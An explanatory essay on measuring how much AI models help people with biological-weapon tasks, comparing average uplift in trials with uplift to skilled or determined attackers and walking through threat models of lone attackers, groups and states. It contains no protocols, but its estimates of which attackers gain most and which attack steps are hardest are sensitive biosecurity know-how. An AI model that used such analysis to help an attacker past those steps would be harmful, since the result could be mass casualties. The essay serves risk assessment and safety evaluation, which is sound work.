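# Average uplift versus uplift to the most capable and determined attackers

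## What uplift is, and what an average leaves out

In AI safety, uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful or dual-use task with an AI model than without it. A dual-use task, such as growing viruses, can serve peaceful ends like making vaccines or harmful ones like building a biological weapon. The large AI developers have published safety policies that make a new model's release depend on the risk it poses, and uplift studies are one of their main ways of estimating that risk. In these studies, researchers set all participants the same task, give only some of them a model, and compare the two groups' average results. Most of the published studies concern biology, and most of their participants are novices with little or no hands-on experience in the field.

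The danger may come from people unlike the average participant, though. If the people who would carry out an attack are few, skilled and persistent, a model could help them a great deal even when a study finds almost no average uplift. Conversely, a model that does little for experts might still turn a small share of many millions of novices into a threat. Determining which case applies requires evidence, some definitions and a little arithmetic.

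### How researchers measure uplift

Participants in the control arm work without the model but usually keep ordinary internet access, because an attacker without the model would have it too. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) states that the model should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet.

Keeping a control arm free of AI has become harder because search engines now build AI into their results, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests. A control participant can therefore get AI help from a plain web search. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had their control participants search through Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries. Useful AI help in the control arm makes the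 measured uplift smaller than the true uplift.

Average uplift is the difference in mean outcome between participants with the model and those without it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to these groups by chance, so apart from the help given, the groups differ only by chance. Statisticians call the difference in means an average treatment effect, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers that name because "uplift" presumes that the model helped, which it may not have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 5.2% of participants with AI models completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the control group. The average uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, although with four successes against five, the gap could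 easily be due to chance.

The same result is a ratio of 0.79, and the choice between ratios and percentage points matters. Headline results are often ratios, such as the finding by Zhang and colleagues that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the ratio of assisted to unassisted performance as the main measure of harmful uplift. Because it has no units, researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways. When the unassisted score is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has enabled someone to do something new.

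A ratio doesn't show the starting point. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through a scenario in which AI raises the share of people able to synthesise a virus. The share rises from about 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and from about 20% to 40% among biologists whose PhD trained them in hands-on laboratory work. The graduates' share grows elevenfold while the biologists' only doubles. But the number of extra successes depends on the gain in percentage points, which is larger for the biologists. They would have 20 more successes per hundred attempts, compared with 10 more for the graduates.

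Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect. A group that already succeeds more than 20% of the time cannot show a fivefold gain, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. A study planned around that ratio would therefore miss any gain among people who are already fairly good.

### Why release decisions turn on added risk

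Withholding a model that only duplicates a search engine prevents no misuse, so the debate about release centers on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this concept for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which developers cannot recall. The marginal risk of such a model is the misuse it adds beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. The paper surveys seven kinds of misuse, from scams to bioweapons, and finds that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

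The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the same definition and treats uplift studies as the way to measure it. Attention to marginal risk keeps restrictions in proportion to the danger, but the report warns that if the baseline includes last year's models, a developer can find each new release only slightly more dangerous than what already exists. Over many releases, these slight increases can add up to a large one. Researchers therefore have to state which baseline they use, because uplift measured against the internet alone is different from uplift measured against the best model already on the market.

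Even with the same tools, people differ in what they can do without a model. How much the model adds depends on this baseline, and an average combines everyone's uplift into one number.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose that each of 1,000 people has a 5% chance of succeeding at some harmful task with existing tools, and that a developer is considering two models for release. The broad model raises everyone's chance to 5.5%. The narrow model raises ten people's chance to 55% and leaves the other 990 at 5%. If all 1,000 tried, either model would raise the expected number of successes from 50 to 55. For both models, the average uplift is half a percentage point, and the ratio of the new average success rate to the old one is 1.1.

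The difference appears once it matters who attacks:

| Who makes one attempt each | Extra successes, broad model | Extra successes, narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 5 | 5 |
| Ten people picked at random | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The ten people whom the narrow model helps | 0.05 | 5 |
| Ten of the other 990 | 0.05 | 0 |

The narrow model is a hundred times as dangerous as the broad one if the ten people are the would-be attackers, and harmless if they are people who would never hurt anyone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes more generally that an average effect can be near zero while some subgroups see large effects in either direction.

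More participants alone would not solve the problem. Researchers cannot observe individual gains, because no one can make the same attempt both with and without the model. If each participant makes one attempt and researchers record only pass or fail, both models yield about 55 passes per thousand, and the data look the same. To tell the models apart, researchers would need repeated attempts by the same people or a recorded trait, such as prior training, that identifies the ten.

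### From success rates to expected harm

The example generalises. Divide everyone who might conceivably attack into groups, such as biology PhDs, other science graduates and the rest. If the model changes only their chances of success, then:

**change in expected harm = sum over groups of (number of people) × (share who attempt an attack) × (change in success) × (damage per success)**

A trial computes something else:

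**average uplift = sum over groups of (share of participants who come from the group) × (change in success)**

The change in a group's success is the only term that the harm formula and a trial's average share. Its weight in the harm formula depends on how many people the group contains, how often they attack and how much damage they do, whereas its weight in a trial depends on whom the researchers managed to recruit.

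Average uplift can misstate the change in expected harm even when the sample is perfectly representative. If a person's threat is their chance of attacking multiplied by the damage they would do if they succeeded, then the change in expected harm per person equals average threat times average uplift, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance measures whether people with above-average threat also tend to have above-average uplift. A representative trial estimates the average uplift but not the covariance. If uplift is unrelated to threat, the covariance is zero and the average is sufficient. The average understates the harm if more dangerous people gain more than others, and overstates it if they gain less. Much of the dispute over novices and skilled attackers is about the sign and size of the covariance.

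Some trials exclude whole groups, so those groups have no weight in the average. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks for a study at Amazon. Outside the nuclear part, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a relevant degree. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training, reasoning that they could not act on a model's guidance. They excluded skilled people partly out of concern that including people who could already mount an attack would inflate the measured effect. That concern looks misplaced, because prior ability cancels out of the comparison when both arms of the trial include skilled people.

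Their other reason for excluding skilled people is stronger, because most safety policies focus on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. That question is legitimate but narrower than the question of expected harm. An estimate of expected harm can safely exclude skilled people only if they never attack or gain nothing from the model.

Righetti has published the closest thing to a numerical version of the harm formula, for attacks by individuals or very small groups that set off an epidemic. Counting only people who could afford the equipment, the central estimates are about 150,000 wet-lab biology PhDs worldwide, 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others. The estimated yearly rates of attempting an attack are 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million, respectively. A PhD is therefore ten times as likely to make an attempt as a STEM graduate and thirty times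 as likely as someone in the third group. But the less skilled groups are so much larger that the three groups' total weights are roughly 1 to 13 to 44, before including the chance of success and the damage. No trial recruits in anything like those proportions. The attempt rates are close to guesswork, and Righetti grades the evidence for them as low.

AI may also change those attempt rates. If it does, the change in expected harm from each group is the number of people, times the damage per success, times the change in the product of attempt rate and success rate. A model that doubled the number of attempts without changing the success rate would double expected harm, even though its uplift would be zero. Researchers cannot detect this effect in an uplift trial because they ask every participant to make the attempt.

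Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that a chatbot with ready answers could make biological weapons seem within reach, especially to people who underestimate how hard laboratory work is. Sandbrink notes that al-Qaeda began serious work on anthrax only after American officials had spoken publicly about the risk of bioterrorism. In the scenario with AI help, Righetti doubles the attempt rate of both groups without PhDs.

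### Three tails

The tail of a distribution is its small, extreme part. People who say that risk "lies in the tail" can mean any of three things.

One thing an average leaves out is the few attackers who know the most and keep going longest. Righetti estimates that of the attackers willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would spend three months and about 8% (plausibly 2% to 30%) would spend a year. Anthropic lists persistence among the real-world factors that its text-based trials, which gave participants up to two days, do not capture.

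Another is the tail of individual effects, meaning the people whose performance improves most when they get the model. The ten people in the example are in this tail by definition, but they need not be skilled. They could be novices who are good at questioning a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so most of those novices left help unused, and a novice who used it fully would do much better than the rest.

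The remaining tail is in the harm done, because a rare attack could kill very many people. Righetti puts the baseline at about 2,000 expected deaths a year, but in almost every year there would be none. The figure comes from a yearly chance of about 0.15% that an epidemic happens, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths if one does.

These tails can coincide, and the case for worrying about skilled attackers is strongest if they do, but they don't have to. An expert may gain little because the model repeats what the expert already knows, and a mediocre attacker who succeeds once with a disease that spreads by itself can cause a catastrophe. Vaccaro and colleagues contrast "worst-case uplift for determined bad actors" with average improvement for typical users. Their phrase combines determination with large effects, but it takes evidence to show whether the two go together.

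### Spreading skills and raising the ceiling

In 2023, Sandbrink distinguished two ways a model can add to harm. It can spread known skills, so that more people can do what a few experts already do, or it can raise the ceiling, so that the most capable actors can do what nobody could before. Sandbrink linked the spread of skills to large language models such as GPT-4, and the higher ceiling to biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data to design proteins and, perhaps eventually, whole organisms.

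Sandbrink expected language models to help actors at every level, not only novices. Historical cases such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo suggest why. A PhD virologist led the cult's biological weapons work, but it failed, most likely because the cult lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written protocols leave out. A good laboratory assistant might have supplied some of that knowledge.

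In the harm formula, spreading skills raises the chance that an attack succeeds, which matters most for groups that are large or attack often. Raising the ceiling mainly increases the damage per successful attack, and mainly for states and well-funded groups. An uplift trial holds the task fixed, so it can detect the spread of skills but not a higher ceiling, because a participant who could now build something worse than the task requires gets the same pass as others who complete it. Righetti mostly models the spread of known skills among poorly resourced attackers, and therefore suggests reading the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

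Sandbrink warned that the distinction between language models and design tools might blur as developers combined them. A language model that lets a less-trained person operate a design tool also gives that person access to the tool's more advanced capabilities.

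## The opposing views: the skilled few or the unskilled many

In February 2026 the non-profit Active Site published a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI models did no better overall than novices with only the internet. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that had a researcher on the trial, reports that the result surprised most experts and forecasters, and that several of them somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk.

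Some people were not reassured by the result, because the trial tested novices and the danger may come mainly from people with training. Others reply that novices are the right group to test because there are so many of them. Sceptics doubt that AI has yet substantially helped either group.

### Why trained people might gain first

One argument for worrying about the skilled few is that getting good help from a model takes expertise. A trained biologist knows which questions to ask, notices wrong answers and can recognise a good result, while a novice can do little of this. *Bio hazards* (2026), an article in *The Economist*, calls this difficulty the paradox of uplift. In the article, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a historian of cold-war bioweapons programmes, explains that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

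If that is right, each improvement in models' biology capabilities helps trained people before it helps novices. A model that sometimes errs is useful to someone who catches the errors, but a novice needs one reliable enough to follow blindly. Novice uplift would then be a late signal, because by the time a trial showed novices completing a difficult workflow with AI, people with more training would have been benefiting from AI for much longer. A developer who waited for that trial before adding safeguards could release several dangerous models in the meantime.

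The attackers who most worry people on this side are not necessarily leading virologists. They are people with partial expertise who lack a particular piece of knowledge, cannot get hold of some equipment or keep failing at one stage of the work. An invented example shows why a single gap can matter so much. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that success at one step does not affect the chances at the others:

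| | Chance at each step without AI | Overall chance without AI | Chance at each step with AI | Overall chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with partial expertise | 95% at nine steps, 10% at one | 6% | 95% at nine steps, 80% at one | 50% |
| Novice | 30% at all ten | 0.0006% | 60% at all ten | 0.6% |

The model helps the novice at every step and raises their overall chance of success about a thousandfold, but the novice still almost always fails. The person who needed help with only one step gains 44 percentage points. This assumes that AI can provide what that person lacks. A model can suggest why an experiment failed, but it cannot supply missing equipment or hands-on skill.

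Many specialists share the concern about trained people. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's February 2026 news report, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. The report gives the example of a disgruntled postdoctoral virologist, who would be more likely to build a weapon with AI than a random untrained person who wanted to cause harm. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expressed particular concern to *The Economist* about people with some expertise. These are informed judgments rather than measurements. The postdoc comparison also covers only the chance of success, not how many people of each kind would try.

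### States and terrorist groups

Nelson makes a broader complaint with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article for *Time* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026). They object that AI safety work concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

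Lone attackers and groups can each be skilled or unskilled. But a group can divide the work among specialists, replace a member who gives up and pay for equipment, so it can overcome problems that would stop an individual. A study in which each participant works alone is therefore weak evidence of how much AI would help such a team.

Hersman and Nelson also want separate tests for chemical weapons and improvised explosives, because making them involves different technical steps from making a virus. They object that some developers publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks. Such attacks would kill fewer people than a pandemic, but Hersman and Nelson think they are more probable and that someone who tries one today may be rehearsing for a biological attack later.

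Hersman and Nelson attribute part of the gap to governments and companies holding different information. Governments have the classified intelligence about who is seeking weapons, while companies know what their models can do and see how suspicious users behave. They propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances could combine that information.

Their article makes a good case for studying more kinds of attacker, but it doesn't estimate how much AI would help a state or an organised group. A state programme already employs specialists, so it would probably gain more from AI that extends what experts can do than from basic coaching. METR accepts that the novice trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Studies of expert teams working on new weapon designs would be substantially harder, because experts are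 more difficult to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define, and dual-use work needs closer oversight. METR wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

### The argument from numbers

Those who worry more about the unskilled many argue that novices would far outnumber experts among would-be attackers. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the chance. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans but only 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs, a ratio of 1,500 to one. Experts would then account for more of the added harm only if AI added more than 1,500 times as much expected harm per would-be attacker among experts as among novices.

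The calculation assumes that PhDs are as likely as anyone else to want to attack. If they are thirty times as likely to try, as Righetti estimates, the ratio falls from 1,500 to 50.

A second argument, besides the numerical one, is that experts have less left to gain. Some already know how to make dangerous viruses, and some already have access to a suitable laboratory. Someone who would succeed 90% of the time without AI can gain at most ten percentage points. But that limit matters only for people who are already likely to succeed. If only about 20% of laboratory-trained biology PhDs could synthesise a virus today, as Righetti estimates, most of them still have a great deal to gain.

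### Motive without ability

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gives a further reason to worry about the unskilled. He argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague is probably a highly educated molecular biologist with a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and such a person seldom wants to kill strangers. Amodei therefore suspects that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, and that this has protected the public.

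A sufficiently capable model would remove the protection by raising a "disturbed loner" to the ability of a PhD virologist. Amodei worries about interactive help over weeks or months, much as a support technician guides someone who knows little about computers through a repair, rather than about a model revealing a single dangerous fact. In effect, Amodei expects a positive covariance between threat and uplift.

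One objection is that many terrorists have been relatively well educated. Amodei replies that this is to be expected when attacks are difficult, because only able people can succeed, even if most people with the motive are less able. He predicts that once attacks become easier, less able people will start to carry them out, as they already do with crimes that require little skill, such as school shootings.

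The reply is good because a record of successful attacks cannot show who would attack if attacking became easier. But the reply doesn't show that many people would. Failed attempts and abandoned plots are better evidence on that question, since some of the people behind them had the motive but lacked the ability.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that bad actors may not use the available help. A disturbed person may lack the patience for months of work, prefer a weapon that suits a military fantasy, or want to kill particular people rather than whoever catches a disease. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately once one became widely possible, but calls relying on these obstacles "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and ideologically driven terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have put great time and effort into their plans. Amodei sees a serious risk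 that someone among millions of people will try within a few years.

This reasoning applies only to destruction. If causing destruction is far easier than defending against it, even weak actors can do great damage, so defenders have to worry about the most numerous threats. Amodei worries most about the strongest actors when the danger is that someone will seize power, because that requires enough strength to overcome everyone else.

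The two camps are closer than they sound. Amodei accepts that AI may also enable experts to do greater damage. He thinks that current models, if they had no safeguards, may soon be able to guide a person through the whole process, but the person he describes has a STEM degree outside biology, not a complete lack of science education. Some people expect the main uplift in 2027 and 2028 to go to those with a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry who are good at using AI. There are far more of them than there are virologists, and they have fewer gaps to fill than the general public.

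### Timing and damage per attempt

People who emphasise the skilled few accept that untrained would-be attackers are far more numerous, but argue that trained people become dangerous earlier and that each of their attempts can be expected to do more damage. They add that a few experts do intend harm, and point to the trained people behind Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme and, probably, the 2001 anthrax letters.

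In the invented ten-step project, if all 300 novices in the population example each made one attempt, AI would add about 1.8 successes. If the 0.2 experts gained as much as the person with one gap, AI would add only 0.09. The novices would account for twenty times as many extra successes, even though each would still have a more than 99% chance of failing.

Now suppose PhDs are thirty times as likely as other people to want to attack. There would be six would-be attackers among them instead of 0.2, and AI would add about 2.6 successes, more than it adds among the novices. With equal rates of intent, AI would still add more damage through PhDs than through novices if a PhD's success did more than twenty times as much damage as a novice's.

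The novices' starting point matters just as much. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the control arm completed the core tasks, whereas the hypothetical novices succeed six times in a million without AI. Neither figure is a good estimate for a real attempt, because the trial took place in an equipped laboratory and covered only part of what an attack requires. But a few percentage points of uplift across 300 people would put the novices well ahead again.

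The reply about timing doesn't depend on these sums, because trained people could be the first to become dangerous even if novices eventually caused most of the harm. Studying trained people therefore makes sense for early warning, but estimating total harm requires studying both groups.

The warning's usefulness would depend on the delay between the two, which may be short. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND. They looked closely at a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 participants in the AI arm who requested materials, 31 made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked. Bad advice from the models seems to have contributed.

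The mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they were much worse at answering poorly written questions. This supports the idea that people who can ask good questions and catch errors gain first. It also suggests their advantage shrinks as models improve, since a novice who receives correct advice has fewer errors to catch. If a year of progress removes much of that advantage, a trial that takes months to run and publish may give little warning, whoever its participants are. METR counted four new frontier models released while the novice trial was running.

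### Doubts about both groups

Sceptics question an assumption both camps share, that AI makes a biological attack substantially more likely to succeed. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public evidence on language models that supply information and help with planning, and on biological design tools.

They found four studies of language models. One reported that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but it had no control arm. The other three compared the models against internet access. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not make clear whether the result was significant. Because half the participants in the OpenAI study had PhDs, the sceptics' doubts apply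 to skilled people as well as novices.

Peppin and colleagues' other main argument is that information is only one part of an attack. An attacker also has to obtain materials, make a live agent in a laboratory, test it and release it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no study linking better information from a model to success at the later stages, and they ask researchers to analyse all the stages of an attack.

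Peppin and colleagues partly agree about design tools with those who worry about the skilled few. These tools take expertise to use, so the risk lies mainly with states and other sophisticated users. Others find this concerning, but Peppin and colleagues think it makes the problem smaller, because fewer people could misuse the tools and fewer routes would need monitoring. They also expect slow and uneven progress, since biological data are expensive to produce and much of the material is proprietary. They conclude that harm from AI in biology is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

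This evidence is now old. The studies that had an internet comparison and named their models used GPT-4 and Claude 3. Small studies can also miss a real effect, so finding "no significant uplift" did not establish that there was none. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. But greater success at planning or answering questions does not fill the gap that Peppin and colleagues identified. Hong and colleagues' trial came closer because participants had to do the laboratory work, and its overall result was consistent with the sceptical view.

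Some sceptics went further in 2026. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, replies to Hersman and Nelson and doubts that any of the proposed attackers would act as described. An angry loner could buy a gun instead. States with biological weapons programmes already have suitable agents, and Mauroni challenges those who worry about terrorist groups to name one that has such plans. Mauroni grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with handling, growing and storing a pathogen, but sees big obstacles in obtaining the right strain and dispersing it effectively.

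These are good reasons to think that attempts will be rare, but weaker reasons to ignore the risk, because Amodei's argument requires only one success. AI could also help attackers overcome some of the obstacles. In Transformer's report, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory work, and other researchers quoted there worry that models could help with it.

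### The facts in dispute

Evidence can narrow part of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. They evidently thought that something besides laboratory skill was holding attackers back.

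The hardest point to settle is probably who would cause the harm. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, so few people with the skill to attack intend to do so. But the argument from numbers depends on how common intent is among trained people compared with everyone else. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to estimate the rate of intent in either group well, or to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops most people.

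Researchers can measure more directly who gains most from AI, but *Bio hazards* reported in May 2026 that the field still lacked good data on whether experts gain more than novices. Comparing experts with novices may also overlook skill with AI itself. Joe Torres, an author of the trial, says that Active Site is especially interested in "AI power users", people adept at getting the most out of models. In the trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model, although pictures may help troubleshoot an experiment. If skill with AI matters more than skill in biology, the people who gain most could be scattered through the population, and a study that sorted participants by degree would miss them.

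Another dispute is whether results from novices predict results from experts. METR's researcher thinks the novice trial is informative about many other threats, because models that score well in one domain tend to score well in others. But that pattern concerns the models, not the people using them. If trained people gain first, a large effect among novices would be strong evidence that people with partial expertise had already gained, but a null result among novices would be little evidence about whether they had. If experts gain little because they already know what the model knows, even a large effect among novices would not predict a large effect among experts.

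A sceptic can therefore take the null result as evidence that AI gives little practical help in the laboratory, while someone worried about the skilled few can answer that the sample did not include the people who matter. To decide between these views, researchers would have to give skilled people demanding laboratory work, with and without AI, in a study large enough to detect a big gain among a few of them. Finding no gain would count heavily against the claim that experts benefit first. A large gain would undermine the sceptics' position but would not show how many of those experts would ever attack.

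## Which attackers would cause most of the harm

Which attackers would do the most harm depends on their ability as well as their numbers, because most would-be attackers would fail. In two published risk models that combine these factors, the most likely perpetrator of a successful attack today is a powerful or highly trained actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous.

With plausible figures, most of the risk that AI adds comes from a different and larger group of people, who have some training but usually fail today and would fail less often with AI's help. This result depends mainly on what share of each group intends harm, and the historical record is too thin to settle that.

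### An attack as a chain of steps

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether the greater danger comes from the many actors (people, groups or states) with few resources or the handful with a lot. They treat an attack as N steps, from intent to the release of a biological agent, and the actor must pass every one.

The model makes two assumptions about power, which covers whatever makes success more likely, such as skill, money and staff. The first is that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 100% for strong ones. The second is that power follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in power makes actors rarer by the same factor. If that factor is a hundred, actors with a hundred times the power are ten thousand times rarer.

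When the steps are independent and equally hard, the expected number of successful attacks from a group of similar actors is:

**expected successes = number of actors × (chance of passing one step)^N**

This product includes the number of actors only once but the chance of passing a step N times, so long chains of steps favour powerful actors. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if an attack happened, the perpetrator would probably be highly powerful. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

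In a made-up example, 100,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. AI then raises the weak actors' chance to 20% and the strong actors' chance to 95%.

| Steps | Weak, without AI | Strong, without AI | Weak, with AI | Strong, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 | 160 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 | 32 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
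| 7 | 0.01 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Without AI, weak attackers would cause most of the harm if an attack takes four steps, and strong attackers would if it takes five. The crossover is at about 4.2 steps, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their numbers (10,000) divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their chances of completing each step (9). AI help of this size moves the crossover to 5.9 steps.

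### Who gains when every step gets easier

With five steps, AI adds about 31 expected successes among the weak actors and only 1.8 among the strong. The assumed help is about equal for both groups in terms of odds, since moving from 10% to 20% and moving from 90% to 95% both slightly more than double the odds of passing a step. But doubling the weak actors' chance of passing each step makes them 32 times as likely to complete all five, while the strong actors already had a 90% chance at each step and so had little room to improve.

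In the six-step row, strong attackers remain the more likely perpetrators even with AI, at 7.4 expected successes to 6.4, but weak attackers account for about three-quarters of the increase. An investigator asking who was probably behind an attack could therefore worry more about strong attackers, while a developer asking what a new AI model would add could worry more about weak ones. Strong attackers also contribute more of the increase only at seven steps.

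Weak actors may get less help than strong ones, since they may ask poor questions and miss errors in the answers. In the five-step case, though, a small rise from 10% to 12.3% at each step is enough for them to match the strong actors' gain.

Comparing only weak and strong actors leaves out everyone in between. Suppose there are also 1,000 actors with a 50% chance at each step. Over five steps, they would produce about 31 successes without AI. A similar shift along the curve would raise their chance at each step to about 69% and their successes to 156. That gain of 125 is four times the weak actors' gain and about 70 times the strong actors'. The middle group gains the most because it is fairly large and its members have a realistic chance of success and plenty of room to improve. If actual attackers are spread out in this way, most of the successes added by AI would come from this group.

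### One step much harder than the rest

Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. In the four-step case, if one step becomes so hard that weak actors pass it 0.1% of the time and strong ones 50% of the time, the weak actors' expected successes fall from 10 to 0.1 and the strong actors' from 6.6 to 3.6. The strong actors then have more expected successes than the weak ones, even though the number of steps is the same.

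When one step is much harder than the rest, help with that step also matters most. One extra percentage point there would multiply the weak actors' overall chance of success by eleven, while an extra point at any other step would raise it by only a tenth. An AI model that explains the easy steps very well but can't help with the hard one would therefore add little risk.

*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that only a deliberate and well-resourced actor could develop a new agent capable of causing a global catastrophe. Whether a new agent spreads depends far more on the people and surroundings it meets than on its own design, so nobody can calculate in advance whether it will. A developer would have to test for spread again after each change, which Montague estimates is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.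 Montague doesn't expect AI to remove this obstacle, because more intelligence wouldn't supply the missing data about the outside world.

Montague cites Sandberg and Nelson as finding that disgruntled students and amateur biologists are "the bulk of the danger". But in their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson say that the likely perpetrator is strong, and that weak actors overtake strong ones only as steps disappear. Montague may be describing the case in which technology has already removed the early obstacles, since Montague later attributes the conclusion to early stages no longer needing huge teams or budgets. The difference matters because Montague presents the hard step as overturning Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion, when it reinforces the conclusion stated in their abstract.

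Montague asserts but does not show how much harder the step is, and offers the theory because empirical data are lacking. The argument also leaves out known diseases, which Montague regards as less dangerous because doctors and officials would recognise them and know how to respond. An attacker who recreated a known virus might cause a smaller disaster than the ones Montague has in mind, but could still kill a great many people.

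Even if an attack requires substantial resources, the strongest actors won't necessarily cause most of the harm. Montague thinks that states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves organisations large enough to pay for the work, small enough to escape notice and malevolent enough to want the result. In the made-up figures, every strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each of the five steps, including wanting to attack. If only one in ten of them wanted to attack, their expected successes would fall from 5.9 to about 0.66, and the weak actors would again have more.

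Specialists who rank attackers without a formal model also disagree. In *CTC Sentinel* (2022), a journal on terrorism, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that most of the significant new risk comes from scientists with questionable motives, proxies backed by hostile states and irresponsible experimenters. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the risk comes from terrorists and other poorly resourced actors. It attributes the rarity of past attacks mostly to technical limits and predicts that many people will be motivated to attack once the technology is widely available. Part of the disagreement is about timing, since Cronin's scientists and proxies can get expertise now, while the post is about people who would become dangerous later.

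### Putting numbers on lone attackers

Righetti, whose estimates of group sizes and attempt rates appeared earlier, combines them in a full model of one kind of attack. In it, an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

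- the number of people in each group who could afford the equipment;
- the share who could make the virus in a working laboratory;
- an operational rate, called O, for everything else an attack requires, such as getting materials and avoiding the police;
- the share who try in a given year;
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, about 20%;
- the deaths if it does.

The meaning of O in Righetti's tables is somewhat unclear. The tables label it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", and the main text gives values of 65% for biology PhDs and 26% for everyone else. By that definition, trained biologists would be caught or stopped far more often than amateurs, but Righetti argues that PhDs would cope better with operational obstacles.

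O must be the share that gets through, and the label is a mistake. On that reading, the three groups contain about 97,500 people able to carry out the work, close to the reported 89,000. If O were the share stopped, the total would be about 232,500.

With that corrected, multiplying the central estimates gives a 0.153% yearly chance of an epidemic, compared with Righetti's reported 0.15%. In the AI scenario, a model helps with planning as well as laboratory work. Righetti raises the laboratory success rate from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, as already described, and from about 0.05% to 1% for everyone else. The attempt rates of the two groups without PhDs double. O stays the same because Righetti expects less capable people to reach that stage, which roughly offsets the help with planning. The yearly chance is then 1.13%, compared with a reported 1.05%. Righetti's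 figures differ slightly from these products because they come from simulations over ranges of values.

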